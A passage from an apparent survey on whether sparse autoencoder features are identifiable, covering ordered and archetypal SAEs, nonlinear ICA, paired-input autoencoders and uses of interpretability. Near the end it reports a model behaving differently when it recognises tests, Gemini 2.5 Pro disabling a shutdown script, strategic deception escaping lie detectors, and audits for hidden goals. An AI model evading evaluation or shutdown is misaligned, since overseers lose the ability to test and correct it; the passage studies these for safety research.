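The objective may still help training. On the synthetic data where standard SAEs reached an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with the true atoms, the ordered SAE reached 0.81. The ordered SAE also used a schedule that froze latents one after another, which may have contributed. In another synthetic test, based on the experiments of Song and colleagues, ordered SAEs were about as consistent as other designs but reconstructed the data less well.

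On Gemma-2-2B, ordered SAEs put matching latents in a much more similar order across runs than Matryoshka SAEs did. Their early latents also agreed well, but their average agreement over all 4,096 latents was lower. On Pythia-70M, ordered SAEs trained on different data sets from the same seed had an average atom similarity of about 0.8 and almost identical orders. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later latents had barely moved from their starting values. If so, the agreement came partly from the shared seed, which is a reason for caution about such averages.

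Wang and colleagues write that the objective "effectively selects a canonical basis". They also warn that choosing the wrong order could suppress equally valid alternatives.

### Tying atoms to the data

An ordinary SAE can place its atoms anywhere in activation space. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each atom to be a weighted average of real activations:

$$d_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, x_i, \qquad w_{ji} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_{ji} = 1$$

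The atoms then lie in the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains all the activations. A relaxed version lets atoms lie slightly outside it. Both versions can be combined with TopK and other kinds of SAE.

On DINOv2, matched atoms of ordinary TopK SAEs had a mean cosine similarity of about 0.5. Fel and colleagues report that archetypal SAEs were about as stable as older dictionary learning methods, without worse reconstruction. Nelson and colleagues measured a mean of 0.84 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2 and found that stability depends strongly on choices such as the starting values. Some of the original instability may therefore have come from details of training.

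Requiring atoms to be averages of activations can exclude the true directions. Suppose two features have directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and both are always present with strengths between 1 and 2. Every activation, and every average of activations, then points between about 27 and 63 degrees from the first axis, so no permitted atom points along either feature. Any two permitted atoms also have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so even two arbitrary dictionaries would look similar. The relaxed version reduces this problem only if the true directions lie close enough to the data.

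Besides stability, Fel and colleagues tested whether a dictionary contains the directions that a classifier uses to recognise labelled classes, and whether it can separate artificial mixtures of images. The relaxed SAEs did better than standard ones on both benchmarks. These results support the constraint for image models, although a direction that is good for reading a class may differ from the direction along which the network writes it.

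### Which features do the changes select?

The colour-and-shape network, again with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, shows whether these rules favour its true features.

| Change | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signed codes | One active latent, two atoms | Composed features |
| Isometry penalty | Two active signed latents, two atoms | Every perpendicular pair ties |
| Target activation rates | Groups with targets of 50 and 25 per cent | Latents for "red" and for "red square" are both allowed |
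| Reweighting | Any exact dictionary | No preference |
| Ordered latents | Two active signed latents, two atoms | Factored features |
| Atoms averaged from data | Any | Factored and composed atoms are both allowed |

For two atoms, the isometry penalty is the square of their cosine similarity. It is zero for every perpendicular pair, so it cannot distinguish one such pair from another, which is the rotation problem of factor analysis. Reweighting cannot distinguish between dictionaries that reconstruct the activations exactly, because their error is zero whatever the weights. The archetypal constraint permits both the composed atom $(2, 1)$ and the atom $(2, 0)$, which points along the true colour direction, because the first is itself an activation and the second is the average of a red square and a red circle.

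Only the ordered objective selects colour and shape, which it does by finding the principal axes of the data. These axes match the features here because the features are perpendicular and have different scales. If the network instead wrote colour along $(1, 0)$ and shape along $(1, 1)$, with equal strength, the principal axes would lie at about 32 and 122 degrees, not along the feature directions at 0 and 45 degrees.

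A small change to the data also shows that the theorem of Nelson and colleagues can apply to a wrong answer. Suppose the pictures vary in brightness, which multiplies the whole activation by a positive number. An SAE with two atoms and one active signed latent can then reconstruct the data exactly only with the composed atoms. This solution meets all the theorem's conditions, and every well-trained SAE of this kind would return the same two atoms, even though the network still stores colour and shape separately.

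Synthetic data are often built to satisfy a method's assumptions, so success on them shows only that the method works when those assumptions hold. Nelson and colleagues, for example, used random directions and signed coefficients, and Wang and colleagues used features with a clear order of frequency. To show that a method finds a real network's features, researchers need independent evidence that the assumptions hold there too, or a test that separates true features from stable alternatives. The absorption score and the classification benchmark come closest to such a test, but each covers only properties that someone has already labelled.

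### Training networks to have sparse activations

Researchers can also change the network so that the assumptions become true of it. Barez and colleagues describe several ways to do this. One uses an activation function called SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's value by its share under the softmax function:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \, \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

If a layer's two neurons receive inputs of 4 and 1, they output about 3.8 and 0.05, so the larger value suppresses the smaller one. This encourages the network to give each feature its own neuron. It is also another reason to treat the neuron axes as special, because the function acts along those axes and rotating the layer would change what it computes.

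SoLU made more neurons each respond to a single property, but it did not eliminate superposition. The networks also contained layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, so features could remain as small values and become large again after rescaling. Restricting one part of a network may therefore move the overlapping features to where the researcher does not look.

A more direct approach fits the network to an SAE. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model around a fixed SAE, so that the model's activations became sparse sums of the SAE's atoms while its performance stayed almost the same. In 2026, Miller and colleagues trained the model and the SAE together and also pushed the atoms towards perpendicular directions. According to Barez and colleagues, each activation then has a unique code that can be recovered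 reliably.

This connects the atoms more closely to the network than in an SAE trained afterwards, because the network has learned to build its activations from them. But requiring perpendicular atoms and sparse codes still allows other dictionaries. Colour and shape are already perpendicular in the toy network, and sparse coding still favours the composed features. The later layers may also read combinations of atoms rather than each one separately, so researchers still have to test how the network uses them. Exactly perpendicular atoms would also rule out superposition, which limits how many features the network can represent this way.

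Sparse weights make such tests easier. Gao and colleagues (2026) trained language models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, gradually reducing the number kept. With fewer than one per cent of the weights left, each neuron received input from far fewer others, and the circuits for particular tasks became much smaller. Removing a circuit damaged the model's performance on the circuit's task, and the circuit could still perform the task when the rest of the model was switched off. These results are evidence about the model's computation that agreement between SAEs cannot provide.

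Sparse models trained this way perform worse than ordinary models of the same size and take much more computing to train. The gap is smaller for larger models, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. The results also apply only to the sparse model. An ordinary language model that gives the same answers may represent its features differently, so finding the sparse model's features does not identify the ordinary model's features.

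## What extra information would make features identifiable?

A redesigned SAE still learns from a single pool of unlabelled activations, and the impossibility results apply to any such method unless its assumptions are true of the network. Researchers can also collect information beyond the activations, such as where each one came from, comparisons between pairs of inputs, or labels for a few groups. This helps if the true features can account for the extra information and rival features cannot.

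### A variable that changes how features are distributed

Independent Gaussian features are unidentifiable because their rotations are also independent. Suppose, however, that the activations come from news and fiction, and that the researcher knows which is which. Two features $s$ and $t$ both have variance 1 in news, but in fiction their variances are 4 and 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s-t)/\sqrt{2}$, whose covariance is

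$$\frac{\text{Var}(s) - \text{Var}(t)}{2}$$

This is zero in news but 1.5 in fiction. Only the original features, up to order, sign and scale, are uncorrelated in both. The type of text is an auxiliary variable, an extra observation that the distribution of the features depends on.

The same idea works for nonlinear mixtures. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, trained a classifier to tell real pairs of a data point and its auxiliary value, such as its position in time, from pairs with a randomised auxiliary value. They proved that this can recover the hidden sources. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem and colleagues built the auxiliary variable $u$ into a model of the data. The sources $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are independent for each value of $u$, with densities

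$$p(z_i \mid u) \propto Q_i(z_i) \exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\, \lambda_{ij}(u)\Big)$$

The functions $T_{ij}$ are fixed, and $u$ changes only the parameters $\lambda_{ij}$. For Gaussians whose mean and variance both change, $k$ is 2 and the functions are $z_i$ and $z_i^2$. An unknown one-to-one function then mixes the sources into the data.

The proof compares the density of each data point under two values of $u$. The mixing function affects both densities in the same way, so it cancels from their ratio. The logarithm of the ratio is a weighted sum of the $T_{ij}$, and each further value of $u$ supplies another such equation. To solve them, the theorem needs $nk + 1$ values of $u$ for which the vectors

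$$\lambda(u_1) - \lambda(u_0), \;\dots,\; \lambda(u_{nk}) - \lambda(u_0)$$

are linearly independent. A thousand Gaussian sources with changing means and variances would need 2,001 values. The features also have to change differently from one another. If the variances of $s$ and $t$ were equal in every type of text, their rotations would be uncorrelated everywhere, and more types of text would not help.

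Solving the equations determines the functions $T_{ij}(z_i)$ up to an invertible matrix. Under further mild conditions, only the order of the sources and a separate stretching of each one remain undetermined. An important exception is Gaussian sources whose means alone change with $u$. Any rotation of these sources is still independent and Gaussian for every $u$, with rotated means, so the rotation remains ambiguous.

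Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on five artificial sources in 40 time segments, using the segment as $u$. They matched each learned variable to a true source and averaged the correlations to get the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Their method scored above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two disentanglement methods failed to recover the sources.

The conditions are harder to meet in a language model. The theorem allows no more sources than the data have dimensions, so it does not cover superposition. It also requires the sources to be independent for each value of $u$, but features of text often occur together. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that such guarantees assume unlimited data and do not specify how much is enough.

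### Collections of data filtered by concept

Causal representation learning tries to recover all the hidden variables behind a data set. Most recent theorems in this field use interventions, which are data sets where someone has changed how a hidden variable behaves, and they typically require about one such data set per hidden dimension. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (*Learning Interpretable Concepts*, 2024) aim to recover only a chosen set of $n$ concepts, using filtered data instead of interventions.

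They define a simple concept as a direction $a$ in a hidden space, where $a \cdot Z$ measures how strongly a hidden point $Z$ has the concept. One data set is unfiltered and can have any distribution. Each of the others favours points where certain concepts are close to certain values, with Gaussian noise in the filter. For example, one data set might favour strongly red objects and another strongly blue ones.

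A case with one concept shows how filtering reveals it. Write $t = a \cdot Z$, and suppose that two filters favour the values $1$ and $-1$ with noise of variance 1. Their densities $p_1$ and $p_2$ satisfy

$$\log \frac{p_1}{p_2} = -\tfrac12 (t-1)^2 + \tfrac12 (t+1)^2 + c = 2t + c$$

where $c$ is a constant. The log ratio depends only on the observed data, and it equals the concept's value up to scale and shift, however complicated the function from the hidden space to the data. No one has to know that function.

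To identify $n$ concepts, the theorem requires at least $n + 2$ data sets, including the unfiltered one. Five concepts in a hidden space of 1,000 dimensions therefore require about seven. For every two concepts, some data set must filter on the first but not the second. The researcher doesn't need to know which concepts each data set filters on.

The theorem determines every concept's value on every input, up to order, scale and shift. It determines the directions in the hidden space only up to an invertible linear map, because nobody observes that space. The result is therefore closer to identifying what a good detector would measure than the direction along which a network encodes a feature.

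On synthetic data with two to four concepts in three to eight hidden dimensions, Rajendran and colleagues recovered the concepts with an MCC between 0.86 and 0.98. They also tested LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, by adding directions computed from differences between true and false answers. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 25.7 to 29.5 per cent, compared with 28.8 per cent for an existing method that adds the average difference. The model's prediction loss also rose, from 2.16 to 2.61. The LLaMA experiment used labelled answers and assumed that truth has a linear direction, so it does not test the theorem.

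### Pairs of inputs that differ in a few ways

Pairs of inputs can identify directions in the activation space itself. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train an autoencoder on the difference between the two activations in a pair. Their example compares "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". Three properties change and two stay the same, but the method is not told which. If activations are sums of feature directions, the unchanged features cancel:

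$$\tilde{x} - x = \sum_{j \in S} (\tilde{f}_j - f_j)\, w_j$$

where $S$ is the set of features that change. The autoencoder reconstructs these differences from a sparse code that can include negative coefficients.

Taking differences can reverse sparse coding's preference for composed features. Suppose we pair pictures at random in the colour-and-shape network with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. The four cases below are equally common, and other signs give the same numbers of active atoms.

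| What changes | Difference | Factored code, atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Composed code, atoms (2, 1) and (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Colour | (4, 0) | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Shape | (0, 2) | 0, 2 | 1, −1 |
| Both | (4, 2) | 4, 2 | 2, 0 |

The factored code averages 1 active atom and the composed code averages 1.25. No other dictionary with two atoms does as well as the factored one. The pairs help because many of them change only one attribute, so the differences reveal each attribute's direction separately.

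The general theorem is that the best solution recovers the directions of all features that change within pairs, up to order and scale. Its main assumptions are as follows.

- The directions of the features that change are linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than dimensions. Features that never change within a pair do not count towards this limit.
- For any two features, some pairs change the second without changing the first.
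- The sizes of the changes vary continuously.
- The autoencoder has exactly one latent for each changing feature, and its sparsity limit equals the true average number of changes.

Nobody knows the numbers in the last assumption for a language model, and they matter. With two extra atoms for the combinations, the toy differences would need an average of only 0.75 active atoms. Joshi and colleagues' language-model experiments used as many latents as the activation has dimensions. In a separate test, when they increased the number of latents beyond the number of changing features, the MCC fell substantially, although the directions became better at shifting activations as intended.

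The next table gives MCC scores on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. The public SAE comes from Gemma Scope, and the probes had access to the labels.

| Data | Autoencoder on differences | Public SAE | TopK SAE | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in two languages | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
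| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

The gain is clearest on the two correlated concepts, but each pair there changed only one concept, so every difference already lay close to a single feature direction. On the four more realistic data sets, the gains over the public SAE are smaller, and the score for biographies varied widely between runs, with a spread of 0.21. These data sets also came with prompts designed to contrast. Joshi and colleagues argue that randomly paired texts would work in practice, but this would be a harder test because two unrelated paragraphs can differ in hundreds of features.

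A test on new data supports the claim that the directions are specific. A direction for changing English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects. Directions from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines on the household words.

### Anchors from known groups

A more direct remedy is to supply some of the directions. Tang and colleagues call this feature anchoring. Given $m$ known directions $v_1, \dots, v_m$, they add a penalty to the SAE's loss:

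$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( \lVert e_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lVert d_i - v_i \rVert^2 \Big)$$

where $e_i$ is the encoder vector of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its atom. When the true directions are unknown, they use the average activation of a labelled group of inputs, scaled to length one.

On a synthetic benchmark, anchoring some features helped some models recover more of the others. The share of the other features recovered rose from 84.9 to 87.6 per cent for a TopK SAE and from 23.6 to 25.1 per cent for a transcoder, but a ReLU SAE still recovered none. In another experiment with ReLU SAEs, 100 anchors reportedly made it possible to recover all 800 features. But the average cosine similarity between a feature and its best match was only 0.44, which would be impossible if every feature had a close match.

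The gains look much larger on CLIP, an image model. With 30 anchors taken from the average activations of ImageNet classes, the mean similarity between class averages and their closest latents rose from 0.52 to 0.85 for a TopK SAE. Some of this gain may be an artefact, because Tang and colleagues did not subtract the overall mean before computing the class averages. A shared offset could therefore make a latent anchored to one class match many others too.

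No uniqueness theorem exists for anchoring, and the toy network shows why one would need further assumptions. Suppose we fix one atom along the true colour direction, $(1, 0)$, and let an SAE with signed codes learn the other. If the SAE learns the true shape direction, $(0, 1)$, every picture needs two active atoms. The composed atom $(2, 1)$ lowers the average to 1.5, because a red square and a blue circle then need only one atom each. Sparse coding therefore favours the composed atom over the true shape direction, even when the colour direction is known exactly.

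Anchoring requires the researcher to know part of the answer in advance, and errors in that part carry over into the result. For example, the average of all red pictures lies along the true colour direction only if colour and shape are uncorrelated. If four fifths of the red pictures are squares, the average is $(2, 0.6)$, about 17 degrees away from that direction.

Labels can also help after an identifiable method has found the hidden variables, by showing which variable is which. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) matches learned variables to named concepts using few labels. Its method has a guarantee for limited data if the relation between the variables and the concepts is linear. This use of labels resolves only the harmless ambiguity in the variables' order and scale.

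### Networks that make the same predictions

A trained network's outputs are another source of information. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that they largely determine the activations of the last layer. A language model turns a text $s$ into a final activation $f(s)$ with $N$ dimensions and has a vector $g(y)$ for every token $y$ that could come next. Its prediction is

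$$p(y \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(f(s) \cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(s) \cdot g(y')\big)}$$

Suppose that a second network, with $\tilde{f}$ and $\tilde{g}$, gives exactly the same probabilities. Taking the log ratio of the probabilities of two tokens removes the denominator, so

$$f(s) \cdot \big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big) = \tilde{f}(s) \cdot \big(\tilde{g}(y) - \tilde{g}(y_0)\big)$$

Now fix $y_0$ and choose $N$ other tokens. Put the differences of their vectors into the columns of two matrices, $L$ for the first network and $\tilde{L}$ for the second. Then $L^{\mathsf T} f(s) = \tilde{L}^{\mathsf T} \tilde{f}(s)$, and if both matrices are invertible,

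$$\tilde{f}(s) = M f(s), \qquad M = (\tilde{L}^{\mathsf T})^{-1} L^{\mathsf T}$$

The same matrix $M$ applies to every text. The requirement that the matrices be invertible is called the diversity condition. It requires at least $N + 1$ tokens, and language models usually have many more. Nelson and colleagues, in their work on statistical identifiability, describe it as an extremely mild condition on the data and treat it as a condition on the model. The two networks only have to make the same predictions, so the theorem applies even if both predict text badly.

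Suppose the colour-and-shape activations are the final layer of one network, and a second network has

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Picture | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (2, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Red circle | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Blue square | (−2, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−2, −1) | (−3, −4) |

If the first network's vector for the token "red" is $(1, 0)$, the second network's is $(2, -1)$. Both have a dot product of 2 with the activation for a red square, and the other dot products also agree, so the two networks make the same predictions.

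The second network preserves some linear relations from the first. Changing blue to red adds $(4, 4)$ for both squares and circles, and changing a circle to a square adds $(2, 4)$ for both colours. A linear probe for either property still works if its weights are changed to match. But lengths and angles change. The directions for colour and shape are perpendicular in the first network and only 18 degrees apart in the second, so a method that looks for perpendicular directions could succeed on the first network and fail on the second.

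The theorem also doesn't determine how either network's activations divide into features. In the second network, the factored atoms become $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, and the composed atoms become $(3, 4)$ and $(1, 0)$. Both dictionaries still reconstruct every activation exactly, with the same codes as before. The matrix $M$ maps every dictionary for one network to an equally good dictionary for the other, whether or not the original dictionary contains the true features.

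*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to networks with different numbers of dimensions and to cases where the diversity condition fails. In those cases, the linear relation holds only for the part of the activation that affects the predictions. For example, if the toy network's only tokens were "red" and "blue", and their vectors differed only in the first coordinate, a second network could replace the shape coordinate with any function of the picture and still make the same predictions.

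Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties networks with the same predictions must share. Suppose a question is appended to a text, such as whether the text is in English. A network represents the question linearly if the part of its activation that determines the answer is a linear function, plus a constant, of its activation for the text alone. They prove that, under conditions on the relevant directions, either all networks with the same predictions have this property or none do. This result could explain why researchers find similar linear structure in different language models, but it does not show that any particular property is linear.

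Roeder and colleagues checked their theorem's prediction on four public GPT-2 models of different sizes. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and measured how well a linear map could align the activations of each pair. The last layers were much more strongly correlated than the three earlier layers tested. This fits the theorem but does not test it directly, because the four models have different numbers of dimensions and do not make identical predictions. In a smaller experiment on image patches, the similarity between separately trained networks rose with the amount of data and the size of the network.

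Real models may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Marconato and colleagues point out that a model of limited size may be unable to match the distribution of text exactly, and that the formula above gives every sequence of tokens a positive probability, although many never occur. If two models' log ratios differ by a vector of errors $e$, the second model's activation becomes $Mf(s) + (\tilde{L}^{\mathsf T})^{-1}e$, and the last term can be large even if $e$ is small when $\tilde{L}$ is close to singular. The theorem also applies only to the last layer. Researchers often train SAEs on earlier layers, where two networks with identical predictions need not have linearly related activations.

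## Does interpretability need a unique set of features?

Labels, pairs of inputs and shared predictions can each identify part of what a network represents, but no one has used them to identify all the features of a large language model. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some see a reproducible set of features as a minimum requirement. Others treat a dictionary as a tool and judge it by its results. Still others doubt that a network has a definite set of features.

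### Consistency as a minimum requirement

Song and colleagues give several practical reasons to prioritise consistency. Labelling the latents of a large SAE takes a lot of work, which researchers have to repeat if the next training run produces different latents. Other teams can't replicate an explanation whose parts don't reappear. Many techniques also rely on consistency that researchers haven't tested. For example, researchers who remove a latent to make a model forget a topic are assuming that the latent stands for something definite. Song and colleagues accept that exploring a single run has value, but they want claims about causes or safety to include a measurement of stability.

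Nelson and colleagues argue that if a network has one true mechanism and two SAEs lead to different accounts of it, the accounts "surely cannot both be correct". They therefore call identifiability a "bare minimum" for certain applications.

This argument works for accounts that contradict each other, but different dictionaries don't always conflict. In the colour-and-shape network, one dictionary may have an atom that is active on red squares, while another has one that is active on everything red. Both descriptions can be true, and they conflict only if they are taken as accounts of what the next layer detects.

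### Features as a tool

Paulo and Belrose call SAE features a pragmatically useful decomposition. They see feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which can then be divided further. Song and colleagues reply that such a decomposition is more useful to science if its parts are stable. This is true, but stability is then one benefit among several, and a researcher could reasonably give up some stability for better results on a particular task.

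In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why they gave up trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them mainly by the tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity, and felt they had learned little about what SAEs could do. They now recommend proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for a real safety goal.

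Their main example is Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The direction was useful even though it didn't belong to a unique dictionary, and SAEs did no better.

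Leo Gao replies in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that full understanding is still the right goal, because knowing a mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is really happening. Gao cites the small circuits found in sparse models as progress. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) adds that when methods compete on task scores, those that beat simple baselines survive, whether or not they produce understanding. The Sonnet result illustrates this concern, because a higher rate of misbehaviour cannot by itself show whether the direction represents test recognition or disturbs the model in some other way.

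A third proposal, in *Scalable End to End Interpretability*, is to train AI assistants that specialise in interpreting networks. People might then no longer need a readable dictionary, but they would still need to check the assistants' explanations.

### Doubts that a definite set exists

In *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) questions the strong feature hypothesis, an assumption behind much of this work. The hypothesis combines the strong linear representation hypothesis with the claim that every feature direction has a single meaning that people can understand. If both were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe a network's computation.

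Smith argues that many concepts have no natural smallest unit. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds. A wide SAE might also learn composed features where the network uses factored ones. In the extreme case, an SAE could have one atom for every data point, which would give perfect reconstruction but no insight, so a longer list of features is not always better. Some variables also have meaning only within a computation, such as a counter that records how often a step has been repeated. The inputs that activate such a counter may not reveal its role.

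Smith also argues that a network can know something without representing it explicitly, an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program might move its knights correctly because of many small circuits, none of which represents the rule for how knights move. Similarly, AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a deep search of the possible continuations favoured it. The program records its choice, but the reasons for that choice are spread across the whole search.

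These arguments are compatible with networks having some features. Smith accepts that many properties have directions and considers SAEs useful for exploration. But the arguments show that finding many features is weak evidence that everything a network knows or does takes the form of features. This strong hypothesis is also hard to test because its supporters rarely define "feature" precisely. One commenter on the essay pointed out that existing methods can't distinguish a network without such features from one whose features people can't understand.

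Song and colleagues argue that a circuit is hard to validate if its parts change between runs. This is their reply to a related objection, that researchers should study circuits and higher-level concepts instead of worrying about individual features. But researchers could keep the parts fixed by agreeing to use the same published dictionary. This would make their work comparable, though any errors in that dictionary would affect all of it.

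### What different uses require

The positions conflict less once the purpose is clear, as with clusters. The table compares four uses.

| Use | Stable atoms | True features | Complete list | Validated detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hypotheses in data | Helpful | Not needed | Not needed | Needed for each hypothesis |
| Detecting a known concept | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, and sufficient |
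| Explaining a mechanism | A useful check | Needed for the parts in the explanation | Not needed | Sufficient only for some claims |
| Certifying that a concept or aim is absent | Not sufficient | Needed | Needed, but may not be sufficient | Not sufficient |

### Finding hypotheses in data

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) argues that SAEs are most useful when researchers don't know in advance which concept they are looking for. For example, to find out what makes people click on news headlines, researchers train an SAE on vectors that represent the headlines, select the latents that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. Each description is a hypothesis, such as that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks.

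The next step removes the need for a unique set of features. Once a concept has a name, a language model can label which headlines contain it, and researchers can test whether those labels predict clicks. This test doesn't use the SAE's activations, so even a latent that misses many of the relevant headlines can lead to a correct hypothesis. Peng and colleagues report that this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting, and that human raters found them more helpful. A similar analysis of human preference data, used to train chat models, found that people often preferred toxic responses.

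Because of instability, a single run may still miss good hypotheses. Nelson and colleagues also note that identifiability keeps statistical power stable in scientific applications. If one run has a single latent for surprise and another splits it into four, each of the four may be too weakly related to clicks to be detected. Testing many latents also produces false positives. If 10,000 latents had no relation to clicks, about 500 would still pass a test at the 5 per cent level. Researchers should therefore confirm each hypothesis on headlines that they didn't use to select the latents.

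### Detecting a known concept

If the concept is known in advance, a detector only has to work on new labelled examples. Nelson and colleagues compared four SAEs on Pythia-160M and found them almost equally accurate on this kind of task, although some were much more stable between runs than others.

SAEs also have little advantage here. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE codes did not outperform those that used the original activations of Gemma-2-9B, even when labels were scarce or noisy.

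Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This explains only part of the result, since a code with less information could still be easier to learn from when there are few labels. Nanda and colleagues had expected sparse codes to make classifiers more reliable on unfamiliar data, but found that this was mostly false. They conclude that researchers who know what they want to study do better to build a data set for it.

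Two latents can detect French equally well but have different side effects when removed, so a researcher who wants to change a concept has to test the edit as well as the detector. Stable atoms would save work because the tests would carry over to a retrained SAE, but a latent from a single run can also pass them.

### Explaining a mechanism

Explanations differ in how much they depend on the choice of dictionary. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which a language model completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. Intervention experiments also supported the conclusion that the model had planned the rhyme.

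Concluding that a model planned the word "rabbit" requires a precise detector and a causal test, but not a unique dictionary. A "rabbit" feature that responded to every animal would be poor evidence of a plan for this particular word. But a dictionary with separate features for wild and pet rabbits could support the same conclusion.

In a second example, the conclusion depends more on the choice of dictionary. When the model added 36 and 59, one active feature represented a last digit of 5, and another represented the sum of a number near 40 and a number near 50. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model combines these features to get 95. A dictionary with one atom for each exact sum might fit the same activations but suggest that the model looks up the answer. The two accounts conflict, so Nelson and colleagues' argument applies.

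Agreement between runs would not settle this conflict, because a sparsity penalty could favour the exact sums in every run. An intervention would be a better test. If the model represents the last digit separately, changing that feature from 5 to 6 should change the answer from 95 to 96 without changing the approximate size. Explaining this calculation therefore requires the true features it uses, but not the model's other features.

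Some explanations of behaviour don't need a dictionary. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its tasks. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they specified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This explains which instructions caused the behaviour, but not how the network processed them, which Gao's more ambitious programme aims to discover.

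### Certifying that a concept or aim is absent

The strongest case for a complete and correct set of features comes from safety. Paulo and Belrose attribute interest in SAEs partly to the hope that one could list all of a model's features and then check, for example, that it "will never lie". An incomplete list cannot support such a claim, and a list from a single run is likely to be incomplete, since many interpretable latents appeared in only one of their nine SAEs.

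The overlap between two runs is also not a reliable measure of how many features are missing. If every feature were equally likely to appear in any run, the 42 per cent overlap between two of these SAEs, with 32,768 latents each, would imply a total of about $32{,}768 / 0.42 \approx 78{,}000$ features. But roughly 100,000 latents appeared in only one of the nine SAEs. Either some features are much less likely to appear than others, or many of these latents are not features.

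Rare features are especially easy to miss. In a synthetic experiment, Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten equal groups and trained SAEs with only 80 latents. The number of latents that represented group $i$ was approximately

$$D_i = 80 \, \frac{p_i^{1.4}}{\sum_j p_j^{1.4}}$$

where $p_i$ is the group's frequency. If the most common group is ten times as frequent as the rarest, with the others following the same inverse relation to rank, it gets about 38 latents and the rarest gets one or two. A dangerous aim that matters only in unusual situations could easily have no latent of its own.

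Even a complete list of a network's true features might not reveal its aims, because an aim can be tacit, meaning that the activations don't represent it. Suppose a network receives a position $x$ on a line and outputs the movement $5 - x$, which always leads to position 5. Its aim is the constant 5, stored in the weights. No activation varies with this aim, so a dictionary of the activations has no latent that switches on when the network pursues it. The aim is obvious from the weights or behaviour of this small network, but might not be in a large one. Smith therefore distinguishes finding examples of worrying behaviour, for which features can be very useful, from guaranteeing that there are none.

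Similarly, a validated detector can miss some of what it is meant to detect. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

Researchers can sometimes use a measured detection rate in place of a guarantee. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group trained a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers tried to discover it without being told what it was. Suppose auditors found nine out of ten such goals and never raised a false alarm. If a model had a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden goal before the audit, a search that found nothing would reduce this to about 1 per cent. The auditors would not need a unique dictionary or a complete list of features. But the estimate would hold only if goals that arise in ordinary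 training are as easy to find as the ones researchers put there.
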